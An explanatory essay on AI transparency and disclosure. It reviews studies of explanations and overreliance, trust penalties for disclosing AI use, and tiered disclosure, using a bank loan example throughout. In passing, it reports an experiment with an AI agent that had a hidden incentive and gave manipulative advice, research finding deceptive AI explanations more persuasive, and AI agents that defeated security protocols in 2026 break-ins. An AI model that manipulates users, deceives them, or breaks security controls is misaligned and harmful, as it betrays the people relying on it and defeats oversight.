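Even if an auditor verifies a disclosure, it may not help the people who read it. A disclosure can affect their understanding of a system, their trust in it, or how justified that trust is. People understand a system if they can predict what it will do, and they trust it if they are willing to rely on it. Their trust is justified if they rely on the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. A loan officer could understand her bank's software and still distrust it, or trust it without understanding it. Researchers who measure only her trust therefore learn little about whether it is justified.

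### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a linear formula, like the bank's. Participants used a version with either two or eight inputs, and saw either the formula or only its predictions. Both versions gave the same rounded predictions for every ordinary apartment, so any difference in behaviour for those apartments had to come from the presentation.

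In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-input formula were clearly the best at guessing the model's predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input version with its formula hidden, although following the model would have improved their estimates. They reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference wasn't significant in a repeat of the experiment with 750 new people and lower prices.

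The last apartment, invented to test whether people could catch a mistake, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The effect was small, accounting for roughly 1% of the variation in the answers, but it appeared again in the second experiment.

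Information overload is the most likely cause. In the fourth experiment, the disadvantage essentially disappeared when the researchers added a note that the apartment was unusual. In the third, people made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than those who saw it in the first two experiments. A bank could likewise flag unusual applications and ask the loan officer for her own view before showing her the score. The participants were online workers with no training in property, so loan officers who use the same formula every day may cope better with it.

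### Do explanations improve decisions?

Earlier studies often reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in those studies the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87% and the two together about 75%, so people would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave.

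Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%. Those who also saw highlights of the words that had influenced the AI scored 88%, which wasn't significantly different. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

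That average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there.

Explanations written by language models are much more fluent than highlighted words, but *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found similar results. Its 320 participants each made 20 decisions, either about whether a student had passed a course or about whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Some saw only a prediction from GPT-4o, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI significantly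 more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

An invented example shows how reliance can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose the bank's software gives a loan officer 100 recommendations to approve or refuse, of which 80 are right:

| | Right advice she accepts | Wrong advice she accepts | Her correct decisions |
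|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 64 + 10 = 74 |
| With explanations | 68 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 68 + 6 = 74 |

She now accepts 82 recommendations instead of 74, so the supplier could truthfully advertise that explanations increase trust. But she doesn't make more correct decisions than before, and she catches fewer of the software's mistakes.

### Explanations trained on human decisions

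In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) got better results by training a model to write explanations that help people decide correctly. Participants judged whether a person or an AI had written a short text. The explanations gave hints about what to look for but no verdict.

The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers who saw ordinary AI-written explanations. These volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers used the decisions to train a program that predicts what a person will decide after reading a given text and explanation. They then trained a language model to write explanations that the program predicted would lead people to the right answer.

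They tested the result on 1,277 people, whom they assigned at random to different kinds of explanation:

| What participants saw | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| The text alone | 50.2% |
| The text with an explanation from one of five other methods | 51.2% to 55.2% |
| The text with an explanation trained on human decisions | 63.8% |

On a second task, guessing the party of an American politician from a speech, the same method raised accuracy from 50.7% to 61.7%.

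One of the five weaker methods trained the model on explanations that people said they preferred, so customer satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an explanation works. Another replaced human decisions with a language model's. The language model, imitating a participant, was right 76.4% of the time with the same ordinary explanations that left people close to chance. A company that tests its explanations on an AI instead of on customers could therefore badly overestimate how much they help.

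The method has limits for a bank. It rewards explanations that lead to the right decision, even if they don't describe what influenced the AI, so a helpful explanation may be unfaithful. It also needs cases with known answers, which the bank lacks for the people it refused. The 63.8% is still well below what the language model achieved when it imitated a participant, so the objection that the AI would do better alone applies here too.

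It may be better to start by telling people how uncertain the AI is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) suggests, based on earlier research, that explaining uncertainty can reduce overreliance, where people follow incorrect AI advice. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which people made better decisions when a prediction came with information about its uncertainty than when it came alone. A calibrated confidence figure also takes fewer resources to produce than a written explanation.

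### What admitting to AI does to trust

People tend to trust someone less after learning that they used AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and trust dropped in each. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives some of the figures. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that he used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Softer wording, such as saying that a human had reviewed the output, didn't prevent the drop, which also occurred among people who often used AI.

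In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann looked for the reason. They asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse where the director had dismissed a colleague by letter. Average trust in the director was 2.38 among those who saw that he had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, and 2.81 among the others. The gap was a little under half a standard deviation, a measure of how much answers typically vary (Cohen's d = 0.46). The results fitted their explanation that using AI made the director's way of working seem unusual, which made him seem less committed and less authentic. But people may particularly resent automation in a dismissal letter, so the drop could be much smaller for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours.

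Other teams have found similar penalties. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* covers 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants rated creative writing lower when they believed that AI had written it or helped to write it. Ratings dropped by an average of 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found an "AI penalty" for messages that AI wrote or helped to write. But *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) mentions a study of advertising in which the effect was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. It also notes that the evidence it reviews comes only from American, Dutch and British samples.

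Public bodies face a further trade-off between protecting their reputation and getting their message across. *The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) tested public health messages on 1,500 people. When the messages disclosed at the start that AI had written them, people found them less credible and retained 17% less of the information, but the institution kept its credibility. When people learned about the AI only afterwards, they trusted the source much less.

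These were messages, and people may react differently when a government uses software to make decisions about them. The interviews about the Austrian employment algorithm are closer to that situation. Most participants still didn't vote to adopt it after questioning the interviewer. But the study had no uninformed group, so it can't show whether the information changed anyone's mind.

Schilke and Reimann warn that this loss of trust can encourage people to hide their use of AI. Ober reports that trust falls even further when someone else exposes it, which gives people some reason to disclose, but only if exposure is likely. Suppose a designer would lose 20% of her clients' trust by admitting she used AI and 40% by getting caught hiding it. She would lose less trust on average by staying silent whenever the chance of getting caught is below 50%. A labelling requirement can change this calculation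 by adding a fine for staying silent.

Compulsory labels can also affect the work itself. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* describes experiments in which people made images with AI under different disclosure rules. The researchers theorise that people who expect a label fear that audiences won't recognise their own contribution, and so change how they work with the AI.

### When trust ought to fall

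A loss of trust is harmful only if the trust was deserved. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI agent that had a hidden incentive and gave manipulative advice. An interface exposed the agent's tactics to some participants, who then rated its intentions much lower than the others did (d = −0.84). If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 80% of the participants who saw the tactics gave a lower rating than the average from those who didn't.

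The drop in trust was only a partial success in this case, because participants' intention to rely on the agent's advice fell less (d = −0.52) than their opinion of its motives. Trust in AI in general fell in both groups after the study, so a manipulative system may also reduce trust in honest ones.

The effects of disclosure on news readers are harder to classify as good or bad. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 40 people were given articles with no disclosure, a single line about AI or a detailed statement. Only the detailed statement lowered trust ratings and subscriptions, yet about two-thirds of the readers preferred it. Both kinds of disclosure led readers to check an article's source more often. The researchers treated this as a sign of lower trust, but a careful reader of an AI-assisted article should also check its source.

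A disclosure can also fail because people don't act on it. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) collected 378 ratings of advice shown under different disclaimer conditions. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5, and participants generally found the advice credible whatever the disclaimer. A warning protects the company more than the reader if people trust bad advice just as much after reading it.

The bank could test its notices by sending half of refused applicants the old letter and half the new one, then counting how many errors in credit records each group gets corrected. More corrections among those who received the new letter would be better evidence that it helps applicants than higher satisfaction would be.

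### Does anything happen after publication?

Disclosure is also supposed to have consequences for the company, such as a correction, a lawsuit or a change in practice. Several of the cases described earlier bear on this:

| What people could see | What followed | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| A good credit score that contradicted CK's refusal | a lawsuit, and an EU ruling on the right to an explanation | strong, though it took years and several courts |
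| Anthropic's February risk report | METR found an error in how Anthropic had counted survey answers | strong for finding the error, weaker for any change in practice |
| Break-ins by AI agents in 2026 | a California executive order on AI safety | fairly strong, because the order cites agents that defeated security protocols |
| The transparency index of 2023 | companies published more when the researchers came back in 2024 | fairly strong, but the result was more disclosure, which may not mean safer products |
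| New York's hiring audits | almost all published ratios were above 0.8 | weak, because employers with bad results could decide that the law didn't apply |

These cases show that disclosure can have consequences, but not how often it does, because disclosures that nobody reads rarely become cases. In the two clearest cases, an expert or a court had to do a lot of work after the information came out, and few loan applicants could have done that work alone.

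Disclosure might also work through the market, if buyers prefer products they can assess. Müller and colleagues cite early findings that transparent models are downloaded more. This could mean that developers value the documentation, or that the makers of popular models put more effort into documenting them.

### Seeing a system without governing it

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford criticise the ideal of transparency. They observe that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They set out ten limitations of transparency, consider it inadequate for understanding and governing algorithms, and sketch other forms of accountability that start from those limitations.

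They separate seeing, knowing and governing, and argue that each can happen without the next. The apartment experiments show seeing without knowing, because people could see the whole formula and still missed its mistake. The bank's applicants would know without governing if a newspaper reported how much more often the software wrongly refuses good borrowers in group B than in group A. The applicants couldn't change the model, and other local banks might use the same supplier. The bank could even cite its openness as a defence, saying that people knew the error rates when they applied.

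Defenders of disclosure reply that it is a precondition for accountability and was never meant to replace it. Under the OECD principle, for example, people should get information that lets them challenge an outcome, which assumes that some body can hear the challenge. A regulator who has never seen error rates by group has no reason to investigate them. CK could contest her score only because she learned that it existed.

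The reply is right that somebody has to see the information, but it needn't be the public. An inspector who can examine the bank's files and order changes may achieve more than a detailed web page. Publication is still useful as a check on the inspector, who may overlook likely violations, as the department enforcing New York's hiring law apparently did.

The critics and the defenders disagree most when a government can afford only part of the system. If a law makes companies publish error rates but gives nobody the power to act on them, Ananny and Crawford's criticism fully applies. Two useful questions about each of the bank's disclosures are who could use it and what they could force the bank to do.

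### What disclosure costs

Publishing the criteria for a decision makes them easier to game. Suppose a bank refuses a loan applicant who is four points short. She can earn the points by paying off €8,000 of debt, which probably makes her a safer borrower, or by moving that debt to a lender that doesn't report to the credit agency, which leaves her owing as much as before. The bank could measure the effect of gaming by checking whether people with the same score repay less often after it publishes the formula. To reduce gaming, it can verify what applicants report, rely on inputs that are hard to fake, and publish the list of factors while showing the exact weights only to the regulator.

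Explanations can reveal trade secrets, sometimes more completely than a company expects. The bank's letter told the applicant that an income of €50,000 or debts of €12,000 would have been enough. A competitor who knew that the formula was linear with only two inputs could work out the entire approval rule from this letter: the bank lends when debt is no more than 0.8 × income − 20, in thousands of euros. With a hundred inputs, one letter would reveal very little. Where a secret is valuable, the OECD's exemption for source code and the EU procedure of showing the secret to a court or authority are reasonable remedies.

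An explanation may also reveal other people's personal data, particularly if it compares the applicant with them. If the bank wrote that it had approved "two nurses in your village with similar debts", the applicant could learn about her neighbours' finances. This problem arose in CK's case, when the court's expert wanted the agency to list other people's scores. Readers may also be able to work out who was refused from error rates for very small groups. The bank can limit its letters to the applicant's own data, publish error rates only for groups above a minimum size, and let the regulator examine the rates for smaller groups.

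Müller and colleagues warn that information about an AI system's architecture may reveal new ways to attack it, and that somebody could exploit its published limitations. This warning is the judgement of a national security authority, not a count of attacks. They also warn that a company that builds on an existing model without knowing its weaknesses builds those weaknesses into its own product. Hiding every limitation would therefore leave customers exposed. A supplier can tell customers at once that a flaw exists and how to protect themselves, then publish the technical details after fixing it.

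Disclosure is relatively more expensive for small firms, because much of the work is the same whatever a company's size. Suppose documenting a system takes 200 hours at €80 an hour, or €16,000. This would be 4% of annual revenue for a supplier that earns €400,000, but only 0.004% for one that earns €400 million. The OECD warns that explanations could disadvantage small firms disproportionately, and could make some systems less accurate because those systems may have to use fewer variables. In the apartment experiments, however, the model with two inputs was almost as accurate as the one with eight. Free templates and lighter duties for firms below a certain size would reduce the expense, but small firms that sell software for high-stakes decisions should still have to report their error rates.

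Companies can also disclose selectively or dishonestly. Müller and colleagues use the term "pseudo-transparency" for marketing an opaque system as transparent, and they warn that attackers could supply false information to exploit the trust that transparency creates. Fluent explanations increase the danger, and Marusich and colleagues cite research in which deceptive AI explanations were more persuasive than accurate ones. A company can mislead without saying anything false, as the bank would if it published its 6.5% average and left out group B. Müller and colleagues suggest an official transparency label with verifiable criteria. The label would need regular checks and penalties to keep it from becoming another marketing claim.

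### Showing different people different amounts

Many of these costs depend on who receives the information, so tiered disclosure gives the public, customers and regulators different amounts of it. Müller and colleagues recommend a "need-to-know" principle, which they compare to data minimisation in the GDPR. For each use of a system, the company asks what information a stakeholder needs to make a decision and what is irrelevant. The principle applies especially to details that affect safety.

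For the bank's software, the tiers could look like this:

| Information | Public | Applicant | Bank | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, limits and error rates for large groups | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Data and reasons behind a refusal | no | her own | yes | yes |
| Exact weights in the formula | no | no | yes | yes |
| Error rates for very small groups | no | no | yes | yes |
| A security flaw that the supplier hasn't fixed | no | no | how to protect itself | in full |

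The main weakness of tiered disclosure is that the company usually decides what everyone else needs to know. A supplier might conclude that applicants don't need error rates by group, and an applicant can't ask for a document if she doesn't know it exists. Tiered disclosure is safer when the law sets the tiers, as the EU does for general-purpose models, and the public version lists what the company has withheld and why.

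The confidential version should add detail without changing the overall message. If the public reads that a risk is low while the regulator's file contains serious reasons for doubt, the tiers have become selective disclosure. Anyone who has read both versions should be free to say publicly that the two conflict, even if they can't reveal the details. Information should move to a more public tier once the reason for secrecy is gone, for example after the supplier has fixed a security flaw.
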